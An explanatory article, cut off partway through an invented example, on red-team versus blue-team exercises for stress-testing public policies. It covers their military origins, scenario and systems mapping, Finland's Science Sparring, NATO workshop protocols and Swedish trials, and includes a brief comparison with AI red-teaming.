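# Red-team versus blue-team exercises for testing policy interventions

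## What the exercise is and what it is for

A red-team versus blue-team exercise tests a policy by having people try to beat it. One group of players, the blue team, carries out the policy in an imagined situation. Another group, the red team, tries to defeat the policy, get round it or turn it to its own advantage. A group of organisers decides what each side's actions achieve. If the teams play early enough, they find the policy's weaknesses while these are still easy to fix.

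People constrained by a rule will respond to it, and some will look for the cheapest response, whatever the drafters intended. The simplest forecast of a rule's effects leaves this out, because it applies the rule to people's present conduct and counts the difference. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) collects examples of such responses. Chrysler designed a small vehicle for 2001 so that it counted as a "light truck" and not a "passenger car", which brought it under less burdensome US environmental requirements. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research in the international whaling rules. Yew and colleagues call such conduct "avoision", meaning that it keeps to the letter of a law, goes against its intent and saves money.

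The exercise gives the job of finding ways round a rule to someone other than the official who drafted it. An official who has spent a year drafting a rule is badly placed to imagine how to get round it, and has little reason to want to. Officials already have some guidance on the problem. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that advises governments on regulation, says every regulatory impact assessment (the study of costs and benefits that precedes a new rule) should include strategies for compliance and enforcement. In the United States, according to the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, the White House budget office uses its Circular A-4 to ask agencies to consider how far firms comply with other regulations, and to warn them against assuming that technology will not change.

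### Players and moves

The exercise tests a policy intervention, which is a deliberate change, such as a law, rule, programme or institutional practice, made to bring about a stated result. Without a stated result, nobody could tell whether the red team had won. The red team tries to defeat, evade or exploit the intervention, while the blue team carries it out and adapts it under attack. The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, describes "blue" in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003) as the owner of the activity that the red team challenges, so blue has a stake in the plan and usually some pride in it.

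The control team, which military organisers often call the white cell, runs the game between the red and blue teams. It sets the scenario, enforces the rules and adjudicates (decides what each move achieves). The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) also makes the controllers responsible for keeping the game focused on its objectives, and warns that they can become a "dominant player" if their adjudication is too heavy-handed. Neutral players represent courts, firms or the public, and their choices can decide the outcome.

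Suppose a city limits short-term lets to 90 nights a year for each host and makes hosts register. The control team opens with a challenge, which is a specific event that blue must respond to. In this case, residents of one district complain that nothing has changed. Blue announces its move, including the means and the intended effect. Inspectors will compare the register with booking records and fine anyone over the limit. Red, playing the landlords, registers each flat in the names of several relatives, who each get their own 90 nights. The control team rules that this works, because the register lists hosts and not addresses. A neutral player acting for the booking platforms then refuses to hand over addresses without a court order. Blue rewrites the limit to apply to each flat, and red looks for ways around the new version. This exchange has exposed a drafting mistake and a dependence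 on the platforms that nobody had written down.

### From war games to policy

Army officers invented this kind of exercise. The Ministry of Defence dates modern wargaming to Prussia in the 1820s, when an officer named von Reiswitz and his son wrote rules for representing tactical manoeuvres and the chief of the general staff, after a demonstration in 1824, introduced the game to the army. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) dates the army's adoption of the game to 1812 instead, and traces the colours to its blue pieces for the Prussians and red for the enemy. By 1912 William McCarty Little of the US Navy was attributing the power of such games to "a live, vigorous enemy in the next room". In the Cold War simulations that the think tank RAND ran for the US government, red stood for the Soviet Union.

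Computer security adopted the idea and changed it, because attackers there could target the real system. According to The CyberWire, the US Air Force hired James Anderson in 1971 to run "tiger teams" against Multics, an early operating system. His 1972 report described a method for breaking in that became the basis of penetration testing. Exercises that combined red and blue teams became popular in the early 2000s. WTOP (2026) describes a recent exercise in which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, tested a working organisation. Multifactor authentication (a login that requires more than one proof of identity) stopped the red team at a key system, but the organisation never detected the intruders, even when they tried to provoke a defensive response.

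Some of the early policy uses were in arms control. Project Cloud Gap, which dates from 1963 according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Project CLOUD GAP*, tested whether possible arms control measures were technically feasible. A 1967 field test tried out the supervised destruction of nuclear weapons. Aftergood reports in *Once Upon a Time the US Led the World* that the test exposed weaknesses in the protection of classified information and in the inspectors' ability to tell real weapons from decoys, and that the final report noted ways to reduce both weaknesses.

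A presidential directive of November 1982 went further and called for a permanent "Red Team" to anticipate how, and for what purposes, the Soviet Union might try to avoid complying with arms control agreements. The CIA's *The "Red Team"* (1984), an internal memorandum on how to set the team up, proposed six or seven members, most of them outsiders, who would have to adopt "a Soviet-like attitude toward cheating". More than a year after the directive, officials were still working out whom the team should answer to. They planned for it to write short memoranda, with no blue team to respond. Yew and colleagues' work on the European Union's AI Act is also a written exercise. They go through the Act's scope, exemptions and categories as a cost-cutting firm might, and nobody plays the regulator. Played games have spread as well, and the Hoover Institution's *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023) lists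 natural disasters, economic cooperation and political phenomena among their subjects.

Some doubt that the transfer to policy has gone well. The Defense Science Board's chairman called the Pentagon's record with red teams "mixed at best". Moran's *Red Team or Red Herring?* examines the Policy Counter Terrorism Evaluation Group, a Pentagon group that failed to help the intelligence agencies avoid their errors before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Moran takes the case as further reason to doubt that red teams are useful in policy. However, that group offered a competing analysis of intelligence, so its failure is a warning about politics and independence more than about exercises between opposing teams.

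People confuse the two cases because they use the terms loosely. The Defense Science Board counts devil's advocates and independent advisers as red teams, alongside people who play an adversary. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* treats red teaming as a separate discipline from wargaming, and recommends naming each team after the country or group it represents instead of a colour. Anyone who reads that a policy "has been red-teamed" should probably first ask whether anyone played the adversary.

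### Three neighbouring methods

A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which participants talk through their responses to a scenario. Organisers can add a red team, but the usual form has no opponent. *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US emergency-management agency FEMA, describes players examining problems collaboratively, either in a constant scenario or in one that changes as pre-scripted messages arrive. It reserves the word "game" for a simulation that often involves two or more teams, usually in competition. The two differ because a tabletop's scriptwriter writes any messages before hearing the players' decisions, so the messages cannot be tailored to exploit mistakes in them. In the short-term lets example, a scripted tabletop could have included a message telling blue that landlords were cheating, but not one aimed at a gap in blue's reply. Scripts do, however, give organisers more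 control over what the players face, as NATO Allied Command Transformation points out.

AI red-teaming shares the name but targets the outputs of an AI system rather than a policy. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines it as adversarially probing generative AI systems to surface harms. The 2023 US executive order, quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), similarly described it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". If a law required developers to have their models tested before release, AI red-teamers would attack the models, while a policy red team would attack the law. The policy team might play a developer that divides its product so that no single part meets the threshold for testing. The law could then fail even if every tested model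 passed.

The two activities also produce different kinds of evidence. Feffer and colleagues could run 22,500 automated attacks on five models and vary only the attacker's instructions. Human players in a policy game will not repeat their play that consistently. Majumdar and colleagues want to bring AI red-teaming closer to policy exercises. They argue that it has narrowed to finding flaws in models, and that it should also challenge governance structures and the assumptions behind a design.

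In a premortem, people suppose that a plan has already failed and write down the reasons. Majumdar and colleagues recommend it as a separate step, before anyone starts to build. It is quick, needs no control team, and may well produce the same first attack that a red team would. But nobody defends the plan, so people don't learn whether the obvious defence works or what the attacker would do next. It would take experiments to find out whether playing out the attack and defence reveals enough more to justify the expense.

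### Four purposes

Of the exercise's purposes, finding weaknesses most requires an opponent that is free to choose its own moves. An exercise run for this purpose produces a list of ways the intervention could fail, each with the sequence of moves that led to the failure. The list does not show how likely each failure is. The Ministry of Defence states that a wargame can show that an outcome is plausible but not that it is probable.

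Some sponsors want to know which of two draft rules stands up better. A fair comparison needs the same scenario for both drafts, the same freedom for the red team and, since players choose differently every time, several runs with different people. Even then, the exercise cannot answer some questions. A game designer writing at War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, cautions that games cannot credibly predict how a new weapon will perform or show in detail what a platform will cost. For a policy, the equivalents are presumably its compliance rate and its budget.

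A third use is training the staff who will run the policy. NATO Allied Command Transformation separates learning wargames, which give the players experience of making decisions, from analytic ones, which give the sponsor information about decisions. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, also treats teaching as a separate purpose, alongside exploration and analysis.

An exercise can also persuade decision-makers to change their plans. In 1905 Major General Grierson of the British Army ran a five-month wargame of a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to carry the army across the Channel in seven days with 42 ships. In the game, only 22 ships were running by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days. One of the game's architects got the results raised in Parliament, and the Ministry of Defence credits the episode with reshaping Britain's mobilisation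 plans before 1914. But even accurate games can fail to persuade. Dougherty recalls in *It's Time to Rethink Our Wargames* that several prominent pandemic games before COVID-19 anticipated both the events and the policy obstacles with eerie accuracy, yet neither prompted preparation nor guided the response.

A single game rarely does all of this well, because the purposes require the red team to play in conflicting ways. To discover weaknesses, red must be free to try anything it thinks of. To compare two drafts, the control team must hold red's effort roughly constant, since a brilliant attack that happens to be tried only against the second draft will make that draft look worse than it is. In training, the controllers have good reason to hold red back, because if red wrecks the policy in the first ten minutes, the staff never practise the procedure they came to learn. But a game restricted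 in this way uncovers few weaknesses. Elizabeth Bartels observes that the simplest classroom games give players hardly any room to use their own understanding of the subject.

An exercise meant to persuade does the most damage when nobody acknowledges that purpose, because a sponsor who needs a particular result has a motive to arrange it. The Defense Science Board judged one large American military exercise, Millennium Challenge 2002, "more demonstration than experiment". The pressure can also be quieter. One tester interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of people who red-team generative AI, recalled a boss hinting on the fifth day of testing that the blue team had better win because this would save trouble later. Eleven of the interviewees described red-teaming that began only after developers had built the software, when any finding meant costly rework. By then the organisation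 wants reassurance, and bad news is unwelcome however well the testers designed the test.

The usual advice is therefore to choose one main purpose. In a 1966 US Naval War College manual that the Ministry of Defence still quotes, Francis McHugh recommended a single primary objective, either to give commanders experience or to give them information. The choice has to come before the design because it affects even how the question is worded. According to War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, broad questions tend to yield topics for further analysis, while focused ones more often yield specific hypotheses.

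A sponsor who wants both discovery and training can pay for two games, each with one purpose. Between 1942 and 1945, the Royal Navy's Western Approaches Tactical Unit did both kinds of work. It used its first series of games to work out how German submarines were attacking convoys at night, and correctly concluded that they were slipping in among the merchant ships instead of firing from outside the convoy. It also ran courses for officers about to leave on escort duty.

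## Turning a policy into something that can be attacked

Once the sponsor has chosen a purpose, the red team needs a definite policy to attack, and many drafts are too vague. Suppose the policy is to help the public recognise trustworthy news. Red sets up a convincing fake news site. Blue replies that the public will have learned to spot it, red disagrees, and the control team has no basis for a ruling, because nobody has decided who would teach the public or how. Blue can also survive every later attack by adding whatever the policy needs, so a game can't test a policy this vague.

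Suppose a regulator awards a badge to news outlets that meet a published standard of fact-checking. Red can behave well until it gets the badge and then publish one well-timed lie, or it can copy the badge. Either attack might fail, but the teams can now argue about specific questions, such as how fast the regulator can withdraw a badge and whether readers would notice.

To get from the aim to the badge, organisers write a scenario, map the people and causes in it, and mark the places where a policy could act. They then write the policy down in enough detail for the red team to attack it.

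### The scenario

Two British projects on disinformation show the early steps. *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) is a report on "epistemic security", a society's ability to protect the processes by which people produce, share and judge reliable information. It came out of workshops that the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge ran with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, and the government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The scenario work dates to 2018, according to *dinner parties and information ecosystems* (2026), from the newsletter distillations/constellations.

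The participants were professionals who worked on misinformation, information technology or crisis response. According to CSER's *tackling misinformation during crisis*, they wrote six scenarios with the organisers: a global health crisis, a character assassination, a state fake-news campaign, an economic collapse, xenophobic ethnic cleansing, and "epistemic babble", in which the general population can no longer tell truth from fiction. CSER used crises because it thinks the things that make a society robust are hard to see in calm times and show up under stress.

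Elizabeth Seger, the lead author, later used a similar method at Demos, a UK think tank. In September 2025, Demos and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute, brought together 30 experts from industry, academia and government to develop four crises. *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) describes them. In one, a far-right chemical attack is followed by deepfakes (realistic fabricated video or audio) that blame a minority community, and retaliatory violence breaks out. In another, corrupted digital records and unverifiable evidence cause the legal system to break down. The other two are a foreign technology superpower using its control of digital infrastructure to cripple essential services, and a run on British banks.

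Seger describes the bank run scenario in the most detail. In it, hostile states wear down confidence in British banks with exaggerated but plausible stories. People then learn of small but real thefts from bank accounts, see them as evidence of a cover-up, and stop believing official reassurances. Panic spreads through social media and messaging apps, helped by deepfakes of trusted financial figures. So many customers move their money that they overload the banks' systems, and when one bank needs emergency support from the Treasury, the public takes this as confirmation of the collapse.

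Seger defends the steps with precedents. In 2019, false rumours about Metro Bank spread on WhatsApp and customers withdrew money, although the bank was solvent. A real fall in its share price had made the rumours more credible. This is good evidence that a rumour can start a run, but not much evidence that the whole sequence would happen. If each of six steps had an 80% chance of following from the ones before, all six would occur only about 26% of the time (0.8⁶). A much less likely scenario can still be useful for testing, as long as nobody treats it as a forecast.

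Seger's bank run scenario ends in collapse, which would leave players nothing to do. Organisers who wanted to use it would stop the story earlier, perhaps when the thefts come to light, and let the teams decide what happens next. They would also want more than one scenario, since a policy that helps in a bank run may be useless after a chemical attack.

### The map

A systems map is a diagram of the actors in a scenario, the pressures on them and the causal links between them. On CSER's map of the global health crisis, adversaries are red, groups trying to contain the crisis are blue, the general public and other interest groups are green, and possible interventions are yellow. Red marks a type of actor in the scenario, so a map can include red actors even if the exercise has no red team.

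For the bank run, a simple map might have arrows from rumours to fear, from fear to withdrawals, and from withdrawals to slow banking apps. Another arrow leads from slow apps back to fear, since customers who can't log in have a new reason to worry. Someone working from a list of threats could easily miss this feedback loop. The map also needs an arrow from emergency Treasury support to fear, because the support is meant to calm people but frightens them in the scenario. A blue team that had drawn this arrow would know before the game started that a rescue could backfire, and could think about when to announce one.

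Some pressures appear on many maps. In the 2020 project, CSER's researchers repeatedly found that modern technology makes it easier for adversaries to spread falsehoods widely, and that people have so much information that essential messages don't reach them. Information providers then have to balance truth against the need to grab attention. People form online communities that reject anything challenging their views, and recommendation algorithms and language-processing systems make it harder for users to judge a source. Seger's list from the later workshops overlaps with this one and adds dependence on platforms, weak cybersecurity and the decline of local news.

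CSER looks for weaknesses on both sides of the map because an intervention can target either side. For example, it suggests fining those who knowingly spread falsehoods, which would raise adversaries' costs, and certifying responsible news sources, which would affect what the public can see.

### Where a policy could act

Four of the seven recommendations in the 2020 report by Seger and colleagues correspond to places on the map where a government could act. It could raise the cost of spreading falsehoods, help people identify trustworthy sources, boost reliable information relevant to a decision, or monitor information systems to detect hostile action quickly. The other three recommendations are to form working relationships with experts before a crisis, fund research groups and training, and build the capacity to combine systems maps with red-teaming.

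Combining mapping with red-teaming makes sense because a map includes its makers' mistaken beliefs about the links. Someone who takes the adversary's side will look for the link that is easiest to break, or for a route missing from the map. CSER defines red-teaming as "deliberately exploring a scenario from an adversary's perspective", which one person could do alone with a map. The 2020 report also covers "blunderers", who do similar damage without meaning to. A red team that plays only enemies will miss them, so organisers should include them on the map and perhaps assign them to a neutral player.

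CSER warns against treating threats as a list of separate problems with a fix for each, because a solution to one may make another worse. The Southport riots of 2024 suggest how this could happen. Seger writes that official information about an act of violence came late, and false stories about the perpetrator's identity filled the gap. A government worried about its own errors might forbid officials to speak until they have confirmed every fact. It would publish fewer mistakes but leave more time for rumours to spread. A map of the threats would show this, with an arrow from the new rule to delay and another from delay to rumour, whereas a list would show only that the problem of official errors had been solved. The workshops can't show how often narrow fixes do harm, since the participants were reasoning about imagined crises and had no effects to measure, but checking a fix against the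 whole map takes little work.

The experts in the 2025 workshops did roughly this. They mapped each of the four crises in detail and then laid possible interventions over the maps. Seger reports that they saw at once that there were "no silver bullets". Seven areas for intervention emerged in all four scenarios:

- local and regional news
- media and information literacy
- the provenance of content and data, including digital signatures and watermarks that help people verify what is authentic
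- cybersecurity and digital infrastructure
- the management of risks from AI
- crisis protocols for online platforms
- government preparedness, with contingency plans that cover failures of information as well as physical ones

The abstract of the project's report, *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger, 2026), goes further and presents these areas as likely to be the most efficient targets. It also describes red-teaming and scenario mapping as ways to "test interventions". "Test" seems too strong, because in Seger's own account of the workshops, experts place interventions on maps and no opposing team tries to defeat them. An area that comes up in four different crises is a sensible place to look first, but broad areas come up easily. Media literacy, for example, would help in almost any crisis that involves false information. Efficiency also depends on cost, which the arrows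 on the maps don't show.

Seger calls each area "a massive undertaking" that often needs new policy and regulation. A red team would have nothing to attack until someone wrote a specific policy for one of these areas.

### Writing the policy down

In an example with imaginary details, blue wants the crisis protocols for online platforms to help stop a bank run. The Bank of England would issue a notice that a rumour is false, and platforms would show the notice next to posts about the bank. The table lists what blue has to decide and what red can do once blue has committed to those decisions.

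| What blue must settle | Blue's answer | What red can do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who acts | The Bank of England writes the notice; platforms with over five million UK users display it | Use smaller platforms and private messages |
| With what authority | A new law lets the Bank fine platforms that refuse | Call the law censorship and challenge it in court |
| When | Within two hours of the Bank's decision, for three days | Start the rumour again on the fourth day |
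| At what cost | Six officials on duty at all hours | Spread rumours about ten banks at once |
| On which assumptions | Officials can quickly tell that a rumour is false; customers see the notice and believe it | Build the rumour around something true |
| What counts as success | Withdrawals return to normal within 24 hours | Cause a slow loss of deposits over several months |

Blue has to name its legal authority in advance so that it cannot give itself new powers during the game. It also has to state the policy's cost in advance. If blue has unlimited staff, red can never overwhelm them, and the control team will not find out that six officials are too few.

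The measure of success needs a comparison as well as a number. If the run would have ended on its own after a day, the notice achieved nothing. It may even have made the run worse if it told millions of people about a rumour they hadn't heard. The control team should therefore decide before play begins how the scenario would go without the policy.

The assumptions usually need more space than a table allows. A theory of change sets them out as the chain of steps by which the policy should produce its result. Here, officials must hear of the rumour and establish that it is false, the platforms must display the notice, and customers must read it, believe it and leave their money where it is. Red has to make only one step fail, and Seger's evidence suggests some that look weak. The Metro Bank rumours travelled on WhatsApp, where a notice beside public posts would not reach them. Seger also reports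 that only 43% of Britons believe the government is trustworthy, so many customers might dismiss an official notice. And the thefts in the scenario are real, so officials couldn't honestly call the whole story false. This last weakness is probably the hardest to repair, because no budget or legal power would let the Bank deny something true.

### Attacking the assumptions on paper

In Finland, researchers attack assumptions like these while a policy is still in draft. The Finnish Academy of Science and Letters and several ministries developed a method called Science Sparring, in which researchers from different disciplines act as the red team and test the policymakers' reasoning. Linda Lammensalo, who organises the sessions, argues in a blog post, *Policy Red Teaming* (2026), that researchers giving ordinary scientific advice answer the questions policymakers already know to ask, and that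 those questions may rest on flawed assumptions.

Much of the work comes before the attack. Lammensalo (2026) describes the process in slides for a webinar, also called *Policy Red Teaming*. Civil servants first meet "knowledge brokers", who link them with researchers, and together they specify what the ministry needs to know. They refine the draft into a document fit for comment, and the researchers comment on how the officials have framed the question. The attack then takes place in one or two closed workshops of three to six hours each. Afterwards, the brokers write up the main points and the participants check the result. The whole process lasts 2 to 12 months, of which the workshops take at most 12 hours.

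Ten of Finland's twelve ministries have used the method since 2020, on subjects as different as nature conservation law and elite sport. In 2024 the Prime Minister's Office used it on its draft plan for monitoring state funding of research and development. Lammensalo reports that the discussion led to new weights for the plan's indicators and the removal of some. These changes are more persuasive than the positive feedback from ministries that Lammensalo also cites, but neither is evidence that the revised plan worked better. An evaluation by someone who doesn't run the sessions would help.

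Lammensalo has also tried writing out theories of change for policy proposals, so that researchers can see the causal reasoning they are questioning. The idea came from a fellowship at CECAN, a British centre for evaluating complex policies, where mentors asked for a theory of change for Science Sparring itself. Writing it showed how much the method depended on champions inside each ministry. Colleagues then red-teamed that theory. More recently, the academy has been working with Aalto University on an AI prototype that would help facilitators test assumptions.

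A session in October 2025 made Lammensalo doubt part of the approach. The session dealt with the possible collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, the system of ocean currents that regulates Europe's climate. Scientists disagree about whether and when it will collapse. Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency wanted to know what a collapse would mean for the country's supplies. Participants worked from a synthesis of the expected impacts, traced the direct and knock-on effects, and attacked assumptions about food security, infrastructure and the climate disruption itself.

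Afterwards Lammensalo worried that they had built long causal chains on "radical uncertainty", which created "false precision". The arithmetic of the bank run applies here too, except that nobody could defend even a rough figure for the first link. Lammensalo now thinks a better question might have been "Where does Finland's preparedness currently assume climate stability?" Officials could start to answer it by reading their own plans. They might find, for example, that someone had based the size of a grain reserve on past harvests, which would be worth fixing whether the currents collapse or some other disruption arrives.

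The new question also gives the researchers a policy to attack, which the session had lacked. A synthesis of impacts contains no intervention, so they could only dispute its forecasts. A plan for a grain reserve specifies an agency, a quantity and a purpose, so people can show how it would fail.

### A document or a game

Critics of a document and players in a game tend to find different mistakes. Researchers reading the bank-run protocol could cite surveys showing that people distrust official notices. A game would be a poor way to find this out, since the players would only be guessing how customers behave. But a game is better at exposing problems that depend on what the other side does next. Critics might note that six officials could be overwhelmed, but in a game the blue team would have to choose which of ten rumours to ignore, and the red team could then focus on those.

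Critics can also take the adversary's side in writing, without an opposing team, as Yew and colleagues did with the EU's AI Act. In Science Sparring, researchers question the draft and can discuss alternatives with officials on the spot, but they don't have to beat the official who defends it. *Enhancing Organisational Capability* (2024), from the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, presents a workshop in which opposing red and blue teams use a set scenario to explore countermeasures against hostile influence operations.

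A game is worth the extra effort only if someone would respond to the policy. If Finland enlarges its grain reserve, traders who hoard grain might well respond, as might a foreign government that sees an advantage in the shortage, so a red team should play those roles. The Atlantic Ocean will not change its behaviour because of the reserve, so having someone play it would add little to a written analysis.

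When a policy needs both kinds of attack, it makes sense to start with the document. Lammensalo already describes Science Sparring as time-consuming, particularly for the brokers, and a game needs two teams and a control team on top of the preparation. If critics can show in an afternoon that customers would never see the Bank's notice, blue should fix that before the game. Otherwise red will win with its first move and the players will learn little from the rest of the day. The game is still worth running if critics find no problems in the document, because they mostly attack what the draft contains. In the short-term lets example, the city's dependence on the booking platforms became clear only when a player refused to cooperate.

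## A round of play, step by step

Once a policy is specific enough to attack, the players need rules about who acts when. NATO StratCom COE published a workshop guide in March 2024 that explains these rules in enough detail for an outsider to run the exercise. The guide covers hostile influence operations, in which a foreign actor uses disinformation and similar techniques to damage trust and divide people. Blue therefore defends an organisation's procedures instead of a law, but the order of turns would work for either.

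The players' main job is to produce a gap analysis, which compares what the organisation can do now with what it would need to do. Practice is secondary, which is probably why the guide gives so much of the day to discussion and note-taking, and so few turns to each team.

### Who plays, and for how long

The workshop takes about eight hours, which organisers can split over two half-days. The guide allows at most sixteen players, eight on each team, to keep the discussion efficient. All of them, including the red team, work for the organisation being tested, because red has to judge whether blue's plans would work there. For example, a colleague would know that the press office has two staff and that one of them is on leave, while an outsider might guess only that it would struggle in a crisis.

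The mix of jobs among the players affects what they find. NATO StratCom COE warns that if only communications staff take part, most of the countermeasures will concern communication. When the centre tried the method in Sweden, the players also included crisis-management and civil-defence analysts and people from IT and security. A contact inside each organisation helped to divide them so that both teams had similar expertise. If all the IT staff had joined blue, nobody on red could have challenged what they said about the servers.

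Red plays a malicious actor with "reasonable resources". The organisers in Sweden did not name the country or group, so that the players would not exaggerate what it could do.

The guide calls for at least two moderators, preferably three. The main moderator presents the challenges, keeps time and takes notes. The others sit with one team each, draw out the quieter players and write each proposal and objection on a whiteboard. Together they perform most of a control team's functions, but the guide includes no procedure for adjudication, such as dice or scoring. If red says that a plan would fail and blue disagrees, the moderators can question both sides and record the dispute, and the game moves on.

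Before play starts, everyone hears a briefing on influence techniques and the usual countermeasures, even those who have already had a lecture on them. The moderator assigns the teams early in the day because people pay more attention to the parts of a briefing they will need in their role. Participants then receive the scenario. Officials from the Nordic and Baltic countries drafted the guide's scenario at a meeting in Reykjavik in November 2022. It describes rising tension with Russia, repeated power and telecoms failures, and a public anxious about who is responsible.

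### The five phases

**Phase 1 is the challenge.** In the guide's cyber incident, an intruder has rearranged the organisation's shared folders, removed some documents and added others. Before staff can finish checking the files, news breaks that leaked documents show the chief executive swindling money. According to the guide, a challenge must be relevant, credible and possible to solve. If the blue team could do nothing about the challenge, the players would learn little about which countermeasures to improve.

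**Phase 2: blue's response.** Blue proposes one or more solutions, using only what the organisation already has. It might compare the leaked documents with its backups and tell the press that it is investigating. As with the six officials in the bank-run example, this limit stops blue from inventing staff.

In phase 3, red replies with an objection or a counteraction. It might object that the comparison would take three weeks because only one employee knows how to restore the backups, a problem that would exist even without an adversary. Or it might respond to what blue has just said by leaking a document that is both genuine and embarrassing, so that blue can no longer call the whole leak a forgery.

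**Phase 4: blue's revision.** Blue responds to red's reply, then says what it would have done differently in its first move if it had known that reply was coming. The response has to deal with a crisis already under way, while looking back tends to turn up things that someone should have done months before, such as training a second person to restore the backups.

The teams repeat phases 1 to 4 for each challenge.

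**Phase 5: sorting.** The teams stop opposing each other and go through the capabilities that came up during play. They put green stickers on those the organisation already has to a sufficient standard, yellow on those it has but wants to develop, and red on those it lacks. The red stickers are unrelated to the red team. The players then discuss what the yellow and red items would require, such as more staff or a particular tool, and which of them would make the most difference. If there is time, they look through the handbook for countermeasures that nobody used.

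Afterwards, the moderators turn their notes into an analysis for the players and for the managers who set priorities. According to the guide, this is the most time-consuming part of the workshop.

The protocol has two weak points. Blue speaks last in every round, so red never attacks the revised plan, and a bad revision can enter the analysis as a solution. Participants also use the stickers to judge their own organisation in front of colleagues. NATO StratCom COE acknowledges that people find it hard to admit that their role has limits or flaws, and relies on the moderators to press them. A green sticker is therefore weaker evidence than a red one, since few people would exaggerate their own department's failings.

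### Three trials in Sweden

NATO StratCom COE tried the method from 7 to 9 November 2023 with the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, which coordinates Sweden's defences against foreign disinformation. They called the trials PSYCAP 2023 and ran three workshops, one each with a municipality, a county administrative board and a national agency. The three organisations faced the same challenges, with small changes to fit their responsibilities.

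The trials opened with the cyber incident. In the next challenge, a deepfake showed the prime minister announcing that the organisation was part of a corruption scandal, and people responded with hatred, threats and sabotage of its buildings. The last challenge was a nuclear incident abroad that might carry radioactivity to northern Europe, but too little to do significant harm. False experts claimed that the authorities were lying to prevent panic. In the guide's full version, people also hoard iodine tablets and protective equipment, so the authorities struggle to buy what their own staff need.

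The blue teams responded in much the same way. They assessed the damage, started an internal investigation and called together their crisis-management group, which worked out what was happening and coordinated with other authorities. Most analysed the audiences they had to reach and realised that they could not reach some groups, so they began talking with the citizens most affected. They also kept their staff informed and monitored the media more widely.

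The red teams targeted weaknesses they knew their own organisation had. They tried to disrupt the internal investigation and the cooperation with national authorities, both of which blue was relying on, and they aimed further false claims at an audience already vulnerable to disinformation. According to the guide, they also used simulated phishing (fraudulent messages that trick staff into revealing passwords) and other attacks on computer systems. Because the exercise was a one-day discussion, players presumably described these moves rather than carrying them out.

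The clearest gap was in monitoring. All three organisations followed the news and social media, but they struggled to monitor audio, video and platforms where people mostly use other languages, and they wanted national help with this. Only one had a structure that would let it forecast threats. The players also said much more about responding to an attack than about recovering from one, so the workshops produced few ideas for rebuilding trust after a scandal.

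The centre also reports strengths, including cooperation between authorities and crisis communication. It concludes that the method suits its purpose, but it designed the method itself and did not compare it with another, such as a scripted tabletop exercise or an afternoon of interviews. The organisers had expected the municipality to find the subject unfamiliar, but its staff took to it quickly because the challenges threatened services they were responsible for.

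After two challenges, the organisations had run out of new countermeasures. The third, a nuclear incident, added hardly any, although it was about radiation and the first two were about corruption. NATO StratCom COE describes this as data saturation, when collecting more data brings no new insights. These organisations may have a small set of general responses that they use whatever happens. Fatigue may also explain the result, since the same people had been thinking for most of a day. The result also doesn't show that red had run out of attacks. An organiser with eight hours might do better to drop the third challenge and let red attack blue's revisions.

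Each organisation received its own detailed results, but the centre published only a general summary because the details could reveal weaknesses. This makes sense, since a list of platforms that a Swedish agency fails to monitor would help the people it worries about. As a result, outsiders cannot see which moves led to which gap, or whether the municipality did better than the national agency.

### A half-day version

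The Psychological Defence Agency's *Röd mot blå* ("Red against Blue", 2025) adapts the workshop for organisations with less time. It recommends four players on each team and a single challenge. The introduction takes half an hour, play 90 minutes and the evaluation an hour. Organisations can run it without outside help, and the agency's English web page, *Red against blue*, has a film that takes moderators through the steps.

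The most useful change is in the order of turns. After the challenge, the teams play blue, red, blue, red, blue, so red can attack blue's first revision and blue still moves last. With five turns in 90 minutes, a team has at most 18 minutes per turn to think, agree and present its move, which favours obvious moves over clever ones.

Both teams sit in the same room and may listen to each other's discussions. This saves time, but it lets red hear blue's doubts, which a real adversary would have to guess. Moderators who want more secrecy can put the teams in separate rooms and carry the moves between them. They can also remove players from a team to simulate a loss of resources, or restrict red to social media.

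When the workshop has met its goals, a moderator can end play by announcing that the red team's resources have gone to other tasks. The ending therefore doesn't indicate which side was winning. The players then spend about a minute alone writing down what they have learned and what their organisation should develop, compare answers with one other person, and talk in a larger group. Writing first probably helps junior staff to say something before their manager does. The moderators give the written answers to whoever commissioned the workshop, who is responsible for acting on them.

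### An invented example: labels on AI-made advertisements

The following round is invented, but many of its details are based on real laws and campaigns. Blue plays the electoral commission of an imaginary country that wants to require labels on AI-generated political advertisements. Such rules are common in the United States. The Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026) cites a June 2026 count of 31 states with laws on election deepfakes, 28 of which require disclosure.

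**The challenge.** Three weeks before the election, a paid advertisement shows an opposition leader promising to close every rural hospital. The leader never said this. The footage is AI-generated and unlabeled, and the public wants to know what the commission will do.

**Blue's first design** requires any paid political advertisement that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do to display the words "AI-generated" throughout. The rule covers candidates for every office, unlike Louisiana's law of June 2026, which excludes federal candidates. Anyone can complain to the commission, which investigates within 30 days and can fine the sponsor up to $5,000. Blue will count the rule as a success if fabricated scenes stop swaying voters.

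Blue chose the wording because the commission wants a label that harmless advertisements can carry too. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of image labels, reports that participants in earlier research correctly connected "AI Generated" with AI content but took "Deepfake" to mean that someone intended to mislead them.

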